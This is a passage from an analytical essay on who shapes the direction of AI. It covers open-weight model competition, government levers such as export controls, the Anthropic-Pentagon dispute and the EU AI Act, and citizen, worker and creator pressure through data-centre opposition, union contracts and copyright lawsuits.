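Nearly all the new developers give their models away. By December 2025, 75 of the 85 developers on OpenRouter had released open-weight models. Only ten sold closed models, and that number had not risen since April. The count probably overstates the number of independent sources of AI, because a company can create a new model by modifying one that somebody else trained.

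Any company with enough chips can download an open-weight model and charge customers to use it. Companies that host the same model have to compete on price, speed and reliability. OpenRouter listed 27 hosts in November 2024 and 90 a year later, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models. A cheap open-weight model also limits what a closed developer can charge for one that is only slightly better. Many cheap open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. According to André and colleagues, DeepSeek offered its R1 model in January 2025 at about a tenth of the price of other leading models.

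Demirer and colleagues estimated the difference across 152 models. Holding test scores and several other features constant, they found that being open lowered the logarithm of a model's price by about 2. The proportional discount is therefore

$$1 - e^{-2} \approx 0.87$$

or 87 percent. One would expect such a discount to win most of the market. Yet the open-weight share of usage on OpenRouter rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December, after popular closed models appeared. The tests may miss real differences in quality. Customers may also worry about privacy or want better support.

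An economic model in the Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* predicts that customers who gain little from AI will choose the cheap open-weight model, while those who gain most will stay with the premium closed one. It also predicts that the closed developer will cut prices for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave. If this is right, open-weight models constrain companies least at the most advanced end of the market.

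Even companies that host the same open-weight model have some freedom over price. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host gains about 1.1 percent more usage when it cuts its price by 1 percent, far less than it would gain if customers saw the hosts as interchangeable. Some of the extra usage comes from other hosts, so total usage probably rises by a smaller percentage than the price falls. This weakens AI Now's argument that cheaper AI leads people to use more compute, at least over short periods. Over several years, cheaper AI may still persuade many more firms to adopt it.

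Widder, Whittaker and West (discussed in the previous section) reply that a free model still needs expensive machines. A start-up that downloads one has to buy or rent chips, so open-weight models can bring more business to the companies that own data centres. Gahntz argues similarly that even if models became cheap and interchangeable, European companies would still run them on hyperscalers' infrastructure and foreign-made hardware.

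A start-up that runs an open-weight model on rented machines still depends on their owner, but that does not mean the owner decides what the start-up builds. The start-up can move its copy of the model to another host if the first one raises its prices or changes its terms, whereas a start-up that relies on a closed model can use it only where the developer allows. Open weights therefore reduce the power of model developers much more than that of compute suppliers, and only as long as somebody keeps paying to train good models and then gives them away.

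### Why the competition may not last

In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Aoki (2026) proposes judging a fast-changing market by several measures, including entry, innovation, changes in rank, switching and access to essential inputs. The market for AI models does well on the first three, and the evidence on switching is mixed. Most warnings about future competition concern access to inputs.

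Korinek, whose paper with Vipra described AI's tendency towards natural monopoly, also described the competitive pressure on AI developers in *Neural Network Effects*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. By October 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and some observers believed that the leading developers were barely covering their running costs. This resembles Bertrand competition, in which sellers of similar products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

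But a price that low leaves nothing to pay for training. The compute used to train leading models had been growing about 4.1-fold a year, which compounds to 69-fold in three years. Low prices may therefore soon force some companies to drop out, and companies with profits from another business can hold on longest. The survivors could then raise their prices, because a newcomer would face an even larger training bill.

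Other advantages could help a leader stay ahead. It can spread the cost of one model across many uses, from copy-editing to medical diagnosis. Its users get used to its products, and their data may help improve the next model. Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a company uses its best AI to develop a better one sooner than its rivals can. These advantages had not reduced the number of leading developers by April 2026, when the OECD counted eight at the frontier. That is some evidence against a rapid shift to monopoly, though investors can delay such a shift by funding companies that lose money.

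The OECD expects the risks to competition to intensify. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 was $660 billion. A company that owns data centres, models and office software can sell them as a package, so a customer that prefers another company's model may have to pay for it on top of the package or give up the package. Businesses that worry about the security of AI agents may also come to prefer such packages. Rivals could then find it harder to win customers even as the price of models falls.

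The OECD also worries about companies that choose who may use their best models. In 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to selected companies because of their hacking ability. The OECD sees this as an example of how early partnerships can give large incumbents an undue advantage. The security concern may have been genuine, but most customers still cannot buy the models, and a price index does not capture that restriction.

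### Four possible markets

Gahntz's scenarios help to separate the conditions under which competition would restrain AI companies from those under which it would not.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains most, besides suppliers of chips and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Companies that build applications and reach users |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Infrastructure owners, with some room for application developers |
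| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | Low | Companies with valuable data and expertise in one field |
| Big AI | No | High | The largest technology companies and leading model developers |

The competition argument is strongest in the Generic AI scenario, where a developer that ignores its customers loses them to one of its many competitors. It holds only partly in Brent Crude AI. Customers can easily replace one model with another, which leaves developers little freedom, but few companies can afford to produce models. In Specialized Frontiers, a manufacturer with years of records from its own machines might have more influence over industrial AI than a much richer company without such records.

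Current evidence is mixed on which scenario is most likely. Cheap open-weight models suggest that models are interchangeable, but their limited market share suggests otherwise. The scale of investment reported by the OECD makes the two high-capital scenarios look more likely for the most advanced general models. Gahntz adds that only Big AI would justify the leading developers' very high valuations. People who buy shares at those prices are therefore in effect betting that competition will weaken.

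### When every company follows the same customers

The example of advertising and crop disease showed that more competition need not widen the range of AI that companies develop. Baumol's theory suggests another reason. In a contestable market, a rival can enter and undercut any firm that has unnecessary costs. This removes waste, but it also makes it hard for firms to fund anything that customers do not value enough to pay for.

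A company might spend $100 a year on each customer, including $3 to make its model work in languages with few speakers. A rival that leaves those languages out could charge $98, make a profit and attract everyone who does not need them. The first company would then have to drop the languages too or lose most of its customers. Competition would have removed its power to decide whether to support those languages, and their speakers would still lose that support.

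Language support shows such a gap. The OECD reports that most models still do not support many of the world's languages, and that they perform significantly worse in other languages than in English. The number of supported languages is growing, but a fivefold increase in the number of developers has not closed the gap.

Customers' spending also gives many AI developers the same incentives. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent usage on OpenRouter, and programmers chose more capable models, on average, than people doing any other kind of work. People improving websites' search rankings used models that cost an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, compared with $0.17 for translation. OpenRouter attracts an unusually large number of software developers, so these proportions do not describe AI use in general, but they do explain why several rival companies would put their best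 researchers on coding without being ordered to.

Competition creates variety where customers want different things and will pay for them. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model led in every kind of work, and that many people preferred a cheaper model to the most capable one.

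## The case that governments have the final say

Customers can punish an AI company only by leaving, but a government can also forbid a sale, cancel a contract, demand documents or prosecute the managers. People who think governments have the final say consider these powers more important than anything that happens between companies, because even a dominant firm may be unable to sell its best product without government approval.

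### What a state can do that a firm cannot

A company's patents, contracts and data centres have value only because courts enforce its rights to them. Governments can go further. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a US president can make companies fill government orders ahead of all others. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can stop an inventor from publishing a discovery described in a patent application. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies but required a federal licence for every reactor. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) notes that nuclear safety rules have become a model for proposals to test and certify AI.

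Governments often don't use such powers. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that invoked the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump cancelled it in January 2025. In the strongest version of the argument, AI companies are free because a government decided to leave them free, and a later government can reverse that decision.

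Concentration may even help the state, since officials can watch five companies more easily than five thousand. Akimitsu cites Sastry and colleagues (2024), who argue that compute is unusually easy to govern because officials can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, and because very few companies make the hardware.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, offer a theory of how a state can use private companies' dominance for its own ends. It starts with how networks grow. A bank that wants to send payment instructions abroad joins the messaging service that most other banks already use. Its joining makes the service more useful to the next bank, and the service's operators learn more from handling more traffic. After some years, nearly everyone depends on a few hubs, and a rival has to persuade many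 users to move at once.

Companies build hubs for profit or efficiency, but each hub sits in a country whose government can give it orders. Farrell and Newman describe two ways to use that authority. A state can collect information that passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut an opponent off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). After withdrawing from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, for example, the US government threatened penalties against foreign companies, even if they had no presence in the United States. The threat worked largely because those companies needed the American financial network.

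A state needs both legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. Farrell and Newman compare two networks to show why. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could use the financial messaging network to gather information and to cut others off. On the internet, the US government could gather information without its allies' consent, but it lacked the institutions to demand that companies cut off whole countries.

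Farrell and Newman argue that network hubs tend to reinforce themselves, at least in the short to medium term. Older theories of globalisation expected dependence to be mutual and lopsided networks to even out. If Farrell and Newman are right, most governments do not have the final say over AI, because the hubs are in other countries.

Companies may also be able to weaponize interdependence. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines this as something an "actor" does from its position in a network, and the actor need not be a state. A cloud company could cut off a customer sooner than any ministry could. The state's advantage is that it can order or forbid the cutoff.

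### Chips and minerals

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC has to follow it in Taiwan. The United States needed the Dutch government's help to restrict ASML's chipmaking machines, and the Dutch have kept the most advanced ones out of China since 2019.

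Nvidia obeyed, but it designed slower chips that fell just within the limits. The department tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. In April 2025 the government restricted that one too, which cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump, and that summer officials agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25 percent share.

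Nvidia persuaded the US government to change its position, but it still needed permission to sell the H20. It also needed China's consent, because Chinese officials were discouraging their own companies from buying the chip. The case shows that a very large company can influence government policy but still depends on government approval.

The export controls may have affected research as well as sales. DeepSeek trained a model on the H800, a chip Nvidia had slowed down for China, and its engineers put much effort into working around the slow links between chips. They might have economised on computing anyway, since it is expensive everywhere, but they would not have had to solve that problem.

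China's government has used minerals in the same way. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, carmakers abroad were stopping production lines for lack of magnets, and manufacturers could only apply for licences and wait. In October the government announced much wider controls, which would have covered some foreign products containing traces of Chinese material. Three weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea. China suspended the October rules for a year, and in return the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. In November China also suspended its ban on selling gallium to American buyers.

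Farrell and Newman distinguish control of a network hub, the subject of their theory, from simple dependence on one country for a good, which an older theory describes. Gallium fits the older theory better, and this affects how long control over its supply gives a country power. Akimitsu finds that concentration in critical minerals arises mainly from refining, not from where the ores are found. Gallium is extracted from aluminium ores, which are common, so other countries can build refineries, though probably not before the next dispute. No competition authority can break up a foreign state's refining industry, so Akimitsu expects export controls and industrial policy to serve the purpose that competition law serves in other markets.

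### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A government can also influence AI as a customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two sides then failed to agree on terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The department wanted to be able to use the models for all lawful purposes.

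In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers who might subvert military systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not back down, and the company sued in two courts because the Defense Department had relied on two separate laws.

Anthropic won the first case in August, when a federal judge in California ruled that the department had punished the company for criticising its views on AI, which the judge called "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The department won the second on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its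 use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Neither side gave way on the original question, so the department did not get Claude on its own terms and Anthropic lost the department as a customer. The dispute therefore shows that a government can choose its suppliers and make refusal expensive, but not that it can make a company build what it wants. The department could do without Claude partly because it had signed similar contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic could afford to lose the department because other customers kept buying, and by summer it had overtaken OpenAI among the US businesses in Ramp's spending data.

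The Anthropic case also makes it harder to treat the government as a single actor with the final say. One federal judge found that officials had broken the law, while two others found that officials had complied with a different law.

### The request to pause code-breaking research

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes for the US government, seems to have got its way more easily. In 2026 AI developers found that their unreleased models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, and the agency asked them to stop this research. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused it. Anthropic had reportedly been waiting since October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November.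 VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less certain that every company complied.

If the sources are right, this is the most direct evidence in the debate of someone outside the companies deciding what AI researchers study. The NSA was also considering permanent rules under which researchers would need security clearances for sensitive work, the agency would see important findings first, and companies would have to limit what their customers could do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Officials have often demanded clearances for work on secret government projects, but rarely for theoretical science.

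VandeHei adds that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what resembled "a secret regulatory regime". Secrecy makes the claim hard to judge, because outsiders cannot compare the models officials stopped with those they let through, or tell whether a company would have held a model back anyway.

The companies had their own reasons to cooperate. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that the two had promptly reported the weaknesses and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that both also restricted access to their cryptographic research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions but called encryption a special case, so a company that accepts an order about code-breaking may still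 resist one about chatbots.

The US government tried to control encryption software in the 1990s and failed. Anyone who could program could write and share a strong encryption program from an ordinary computer, so there were too many people for officials to stop. The AI research at issue, by contrast, needs advanced models and a great deal of compute, and a request to three companies reportedly halted much of it. But a pause in the United States does not bind researchers elsewhere, and Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that other countries also have AI laboratories.

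### The EU's AI Act

The European Union relies on a published law rather than private requests. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €300 billion could be fined up to €9 billion.

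European law has already changed products. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) notes that in 2024 Meta let only users in the EU, where data-protection law gave them the right, refuse to have their data used for AI training. Meta complied with that law even though the company is worth far more than any regulator's budget.

Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta blamed regulatory uncertainty for its decision to withhold models that handle both images and text from customers in Europe. The power to order a company to withdraw a model does not help a government that wants the company to release one.

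The enforcement powers are only months old, so how politicians wrote and amended the law is better evidence of who gives way. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028. Companies had complained about the cost and the lack of technical standards, and the EU gave way on this part of the law before the duties had started.

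Parra-Orlandoni and her colleagues identify a further limit, which is that regulators concentrate on the later stages of an AI system's life, such as its release and use, after developers have chosen its design. The Commission can object to a finished model, but by then the developer has already decided which problem it should solve.

### Public computing and "sovereign AI"

A government that wants different research could pay for it. Some public computing programmes give university researchers an alternative to companies' computers. Public computing programmes also support "sovereign AI", which usually means models and data centres that a country controls under its own laws, so that no foreign government or company can switch them off.

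Public AI investments are small beside private spending. The five largest US technology companies were expected to spend $660 billion in 2026, or about $1.8 billion a day. In 2023 a US government task force proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years, which the companies would spend in about a day and a half. The EU plans a fund of €20 billion, or roughly $23 billion, to help build up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That equals about 13 days of the companies' spending, and the plan also depends on private partners.

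Comparing total spending understates what public programmes can do for research, because most private data centres serve customers rather than researchers. A university group studying crop disease does not need 100,000 chips. A modest public programme could pay for many such groups, but it could not train a rival to the most capable general models.

Public money also goes back to the same suppliers. The pilot of the US research resource, which began in January 2024, relied partly on donated technology from Nvidia and cloud credits from Microsoft. European gigafactories will probably need Nvidia's chips as well. A government can decide who uses these machines, which is valuable, but still depend on an American company for the next generation of hardware.

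### China as a test

If governments have the final say, China should show it most clearly, because courts and political opponents constrain its leaders less. In 2017 the government published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030, and it later named companies to lead particular fields, such as Baidu for self-driving cars. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a policy that treats AI as a strategic industry, as infrastructure subject to security rules, and as a source of content that platforms must police. Companies need official approval before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

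When a company and the state conflict directly, the state wins. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the huge share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, days after its founder Jack Ma had criticised them in public. The following April they fined its sister company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. Alibaba accepted the penalty and promised to comply. Google's managers would be unlikely to respond to a fine that way.

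A government can win such conflicts and still fail to direct research. DeepSeek, whose model surprised investors around the world in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund and was not among the companies the Chinese state had chosen to lead. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials then encouraged it to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company, rather than Nvidia. DeepSeek's engineers went back to Nvidia's chips for training, not out of defiance but because of persistent technical problems that officials could not fix by giving orders.

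The Chinese government could discipline any company, but it still wanted companies to invest. Investment in Chinese technology companies fell after the crackdown, and officials began to promise private business more support. In February 2025 Xi invited leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, to a televised meeting.

### Why governments need business to invest

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that markets punish some reforms automatically. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, gives the example of a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Employers hire fewer people, investors move their money abroad, and voters blame the government for the unemployment. Politicians foresee this, so they do not propose the reform.

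Governments accommodate business even when nobody threatens them. A government can forbid a factory to pollute, but in a market economy it cannot normally order anyone to build one, so it has to offer incentives such as low taxes or light regulation. Lindblom had earlier called this the "privileged position of business". Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies the idea to Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of the German state of Brandenburg, where Tesla built a factory.

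France is a larger example. François Mitterrand's government came to power in 1981, nationalised major banks and industrial groups, and raised wages and benefits. Money left the country, and the government devalued the franc three times. In 1983 it turned to austerity, as it still needed private investment even though it owned major banks.

The same pressure applies to AI. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how companies warn that the cost of regulation will drive development elsewhere, while governments deregulate in the name of innovation and competition with other countries. A minister may not know whether the warning is true. But the loss of a data centre to a neighbouring country is visible at once, while a harm that regulation would have prevented is uncertain and may happen only after the minister has left office.

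Lindblom's argument does not depend on concentration. If a thousand small developers each separately chose to invest elsewhere, the government would face the same loss. Breaking up the largest companies would therefore leave much of this pressure on governments in place. Concentration matters when a single company's investment is large enough for a government to bargain over it directly with the company.

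Before a company builds a data centre, it can seek better terms from one country by threatening to build in another. Afterwards it cannot recover most of the cost by leaving, so the government can be stricter, although the company may still be choosing a site for its next one. Governments with large markets also have more leverage than those with small ones. The EU could pass its data-protection law because few companies wanted to give up its hundreds of millions of customers.

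### Lobbying, staff and suppliers

Companies also try to influence governments directly. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales (2017), who argues that companies can turn market power into political power and then use it to protect their markets. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, calculated in 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year lobbying EU institutions.

Some of this influence affects which policies seem reasonable. Leach analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants, who came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, presented some forms of regulation as sensible and dismissed others as impractical or even anti-American. Leach also cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that industry executives had described privacy as a matter of individual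 choice at more than fifteen earlier hearings before another Senate committee. That description favours consent forms over limits on what companies may collect.

Transcripts can show what senators heard but not why Congress acted or failed to act. Senators might have opposed stricter laws even if they had heard from no one in the industry. Still, a senator who hears mainly from companies will find it hard to judge which of their objections are true.

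People also move between industry and government. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission that recommended a national research computing system to the US government in 2020. Leach recalls Whittaker's criticism that such a system would spend public money on the large models the industry already favoured. In 2025 the US Army made senior technology executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time officers to advise it. Such people bring knowledge that governments badly need, along with their former colleagues' view of what is possible.

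Small companies can also have this kind of access. In late 2023 the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for foundation models in the AI Act. Mistral, a French developer then less than a year old, also opposed them, and a former French digital minister, Cédric O, was advising it. The final law kept binding rules but imposed lighter duties on most models. The French government wanted a national champion, which gave Mistral influence out of proportion to its market share.

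Reliance on private suppliers may be the hardest problem to solve. In the Anthropic case, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Defense Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop the model from performing military tasks. The department won because the judges accepted that a supplier could have this power over it. The NSA has more technical expertise than any other federal agency, according to VandeHei, yet it learned from the companies how fast their models were advancing on encryption.

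## The case that citizens, workers and creators can change the direction

AI companies need things that other people can withhold: land and electricity for data centres, staff who are hard to replace, writing and music that others own, and customers' trust. According to the fourth view, people who organise around any of these can change what companies build and how others use it. The AI Now Institute accepts that a handful of companies own the resources the industry runs on, but argues that "there is nothing about artificial intelligence that is inevitable".

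Organising is the main difficulty. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share. Suppose a law would save 10 million people $20 each and cost one company $100 million. The people would gain twice what the company would lose. But few of them would spend a day campaigning for $20, and each would get the money even if others did the work. The company, however, would still save money if it spent $50 million to stop the law. Groups that win have usually found a way around this problem. The neighbours of a building site each have a lot to lose, a union collects dues from its members, and a class action lets a few people sue on behalf of thousands.

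### Local opposition to data centres

Developers need permission to build data centres. In most of the United States, a council or county board decides whether farmland can become industrial land, and residents can vote its members out. Residents have the most leverage before the board approves a project. Afterwards, the developer may have "vested rights" to build under the old rules even if a new board changes them.

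Three organisations count how often opponents of data centres succeed, but they define success differently. Data Center Watch, a project of the company 10a Labs, counts every project that local opposition blocked or delayed. Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations, and Relae counts projects that community pressure stopped. The table combines their figures from Fortune (2026), Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

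| Period | Counted by | Outcome | US projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | At least 25 | Not given |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
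| July to September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

The largest totals are the weakest evidence of what opponents achieved, because they count a short delay the same as a permanent refusal. Projects also run late for other reasons. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could slip, partly because power and grid equipment were scarce. A developer that cannot get a grid connection loses little by withdrawing, and may let neighbours take credit for stopping the project. Relae's figures are more informative because they show how each project ended. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five.

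Amazon's plan for Loudoun County, Virginia, shows that a determined board can stop a data centre. The company had agreed to pay $427 million for a campus of George Washington University. The university kept the buyer's name secret until the student newspaper found it. Hong (2026), in *Amazon abandons $427 million GW campus data center plan*, reports that Amazon dropped the plan in October 2026 and promised not to sue. It will give the county about 25 acres worth $65 million and another $5 million for affordable housing, and most of the remaining land should become homes. But Loudoun could afford to turn down a data centre because it already had about 233 data-centre buildings, which supplied 39 percent of the county's budget.

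Amazon also had other places to build. Two weeks earlier it had reached a $6 billion agreement with King George County, also in Virginia, for a campus on the site of a former coal power plant. Scott (2026) notes in *King George reaches data center campus deal with Amazon* that the county recognised the company's vested rights there. The King George deal came first, so it was not a response to Loudoun's refusal. Still, a company with many sites can give one up more easily than a town can stop them all. When Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, Minnesota, the neighbouring city of Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium, which did not apply in Minnesota.

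Some towns cannot stop a project within their borders. In Saline, Michigan, work on a $16 billion data centre began weeks after a local vote against it, according to Fortune. The developer had sued the township for refusing to rezone the site, and the township settled rather than risk an expensive defeat.

Opponents have therefore turned to state governments. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes the first statewide pause, which New York's governor ordered in July 2026 for new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. Maine's legislators passed an 18-month pause, but the governor vetoed it after they declined to exempt one project. The campaign there still raised the cost of building, because the state ended its tax incentives for data centres. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reports that the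 tracking website Data Centers on the Ballot counted 33 local measures against data centres that had passed or were ahead on election night in November. Some of these were bans, and others only advised officials to be strict. Supporters of construction won only one contest, in North Dakota.

So far the campaigns have changed where and when companies build much more than how much they build. Vincent (2026), using figures from the property company CBRE, reports record construction in the first half of 2026, with Atlanta overtaking Northern Virginia. The 25 cancelled projects that Heatmap Pro counted would have used 4.7 gigawatts, while analysts expect US data centres to need 106 gigawatts by 2035.

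Wider restrictions could affect the direction of AI if they left companies able to build far fewer data centres. Compute would cost more to rent, and developers would have more reason to prefer small models. But companies that already own data centres could charge those higher prices. Amazon already has hundreds, while a newcomer needs planning permission for its first. The AI Now Institute presents local campaigns as part of a wider effort against corporate concentration, and a shortage of new data centres could work against that aim.

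### Union agreements

Workers have leverage when an employer cannot replace them quickly. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, a union of about 11,500 film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days. Its members knew that studios might soon use an AI model to write a first draft and pay a writer only to improve it. If a full script costs $100,000 and a rewrite $35,000, the studio would save $65,000.

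The agreement that ended the strike removed most of that saving. Studios may not treat a model's output as "literary material", the category that determines writers' credit and pay, so a writer who starts from an AI draft still gets the credit and fee for an original script. Studios must also tell writers when material they provide was generated by AI. They cannot require writers to use AI, but writers may choose to if the studio agrees. These terms resemble what Acemoglu and Johnson recommend, since they discourage replacing workers but still let workers use the tool. The agreement did not stop AI companies, which had not signed it, from training models on scripts. The guild only reserved its right to object.

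Later agreements in particular trades went further. Video-game performers struck for almost a year before winning a contract in 2025 that requires companies to get their consent before making a digital copy of their voice or body. Performers can also suspend that consent during a strike, so studios can't use the copies to keep recording. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in February 2025 that keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports until 2030. The dockworkers clearly changed which technology their employers may use, but other people may bear the cost, because importers pay more if the ports are slower than they could have been.

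An agreement matters only if somebody enforces it. Journalists at the news company Politico had a contract that required 60 days' notice before managers introduced AI that would significantly affect their work. The company published AI-written summaries of live political events without giving notice, and in 2025 an arbitrator ruled that it had broken the contract.

Only about 6 percent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, so few can bargain collectively. Freelance translators and illustrators, whose work AI can often imitate, are in a worse position because US competition law may treat them as businesses and their joint bargaining as price fixing.

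### Lawsuits by creators

Copyright lets creators demand money from a company that never employed them, a power most workers lack. US law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each copied work without proof of how much the owner lost, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. One award would be small for a large AI company, but a class action can combine hundreds of thousands of them.

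The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Alsup then let the authors sue on behalf of other copyright owners. With about 482,000 books in the case, the minimum award came to

$$482{,}000 \times \$750 \approx \$360 \text{ million}$$

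and the maximum to more than $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026, after authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books. The judge rejected objections that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

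The settlement transfers a large sum to people who could not have won it separately, but it had little effect on AI itself. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to retrain its models, and it had started buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued. When it agreed to the settlement in September 2025, investors valued the company at $183 billion, so the settlement cost less than 1 percent of its value. A start-up might not have survived the same bill. Lawsuits that impose the same penalties on every developer can therefore strengthen the richest ones. They have also pushed companies to license data, which costs money too.

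Music companies have come closer to changing a product. In 2024, the three major record companies sued Suno and Udio, whose models generate songs from written descriptions. When Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, Udio immediately stopped users from downloading the songs they generated and agreed to build a new service with licensed music. A month later, Warner settled with Suno, which promised to replace its models with licensed ones. The plaintiffs were a concentrated industry, so the settlements fit Galbraith's idea that large sellers and large buyers restrain each other. They are weaker evidence for the power of individual musicians, whose share depends on their contracts with the record companies.

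### Votes and campaign money

People with no union or copyright can still act on AI by voting, although voters choose a candidate for many reasons. In an NBC exit poll that Whalen cites, 56 percent of voters in November 2026 said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That shows interest in the subject, but not which candidates benefited. In *Briefing 09/24/2026*, Data Center Watch (2026) had found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decided elections.

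Both sides of the argument over regulation spent heavily. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who want stronger safeguards, received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. The two groups' advertisements were therefore partly a contest between two AI companies and their investors.

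It is hard to tell what either side's money achieved. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, which would have helped many of the candidates either group supported or opposed. A new federal law would still need President Trump's signature.

In an older case, pressure from campaigners in California led to an AI law, but only after its supporters gave up the provisions that would have constrained developers most. In 2024 the state's legislators passed a bill requiring developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. The governor vetoed it after many technology companies objected. Campaign groups including Encode, which began as a student organisation, then sponsored a narrower bill, which the governor signed in September 2025. Large developers must now publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious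 incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and companies remain free to choose what they build.

### Staff dissent and reputation

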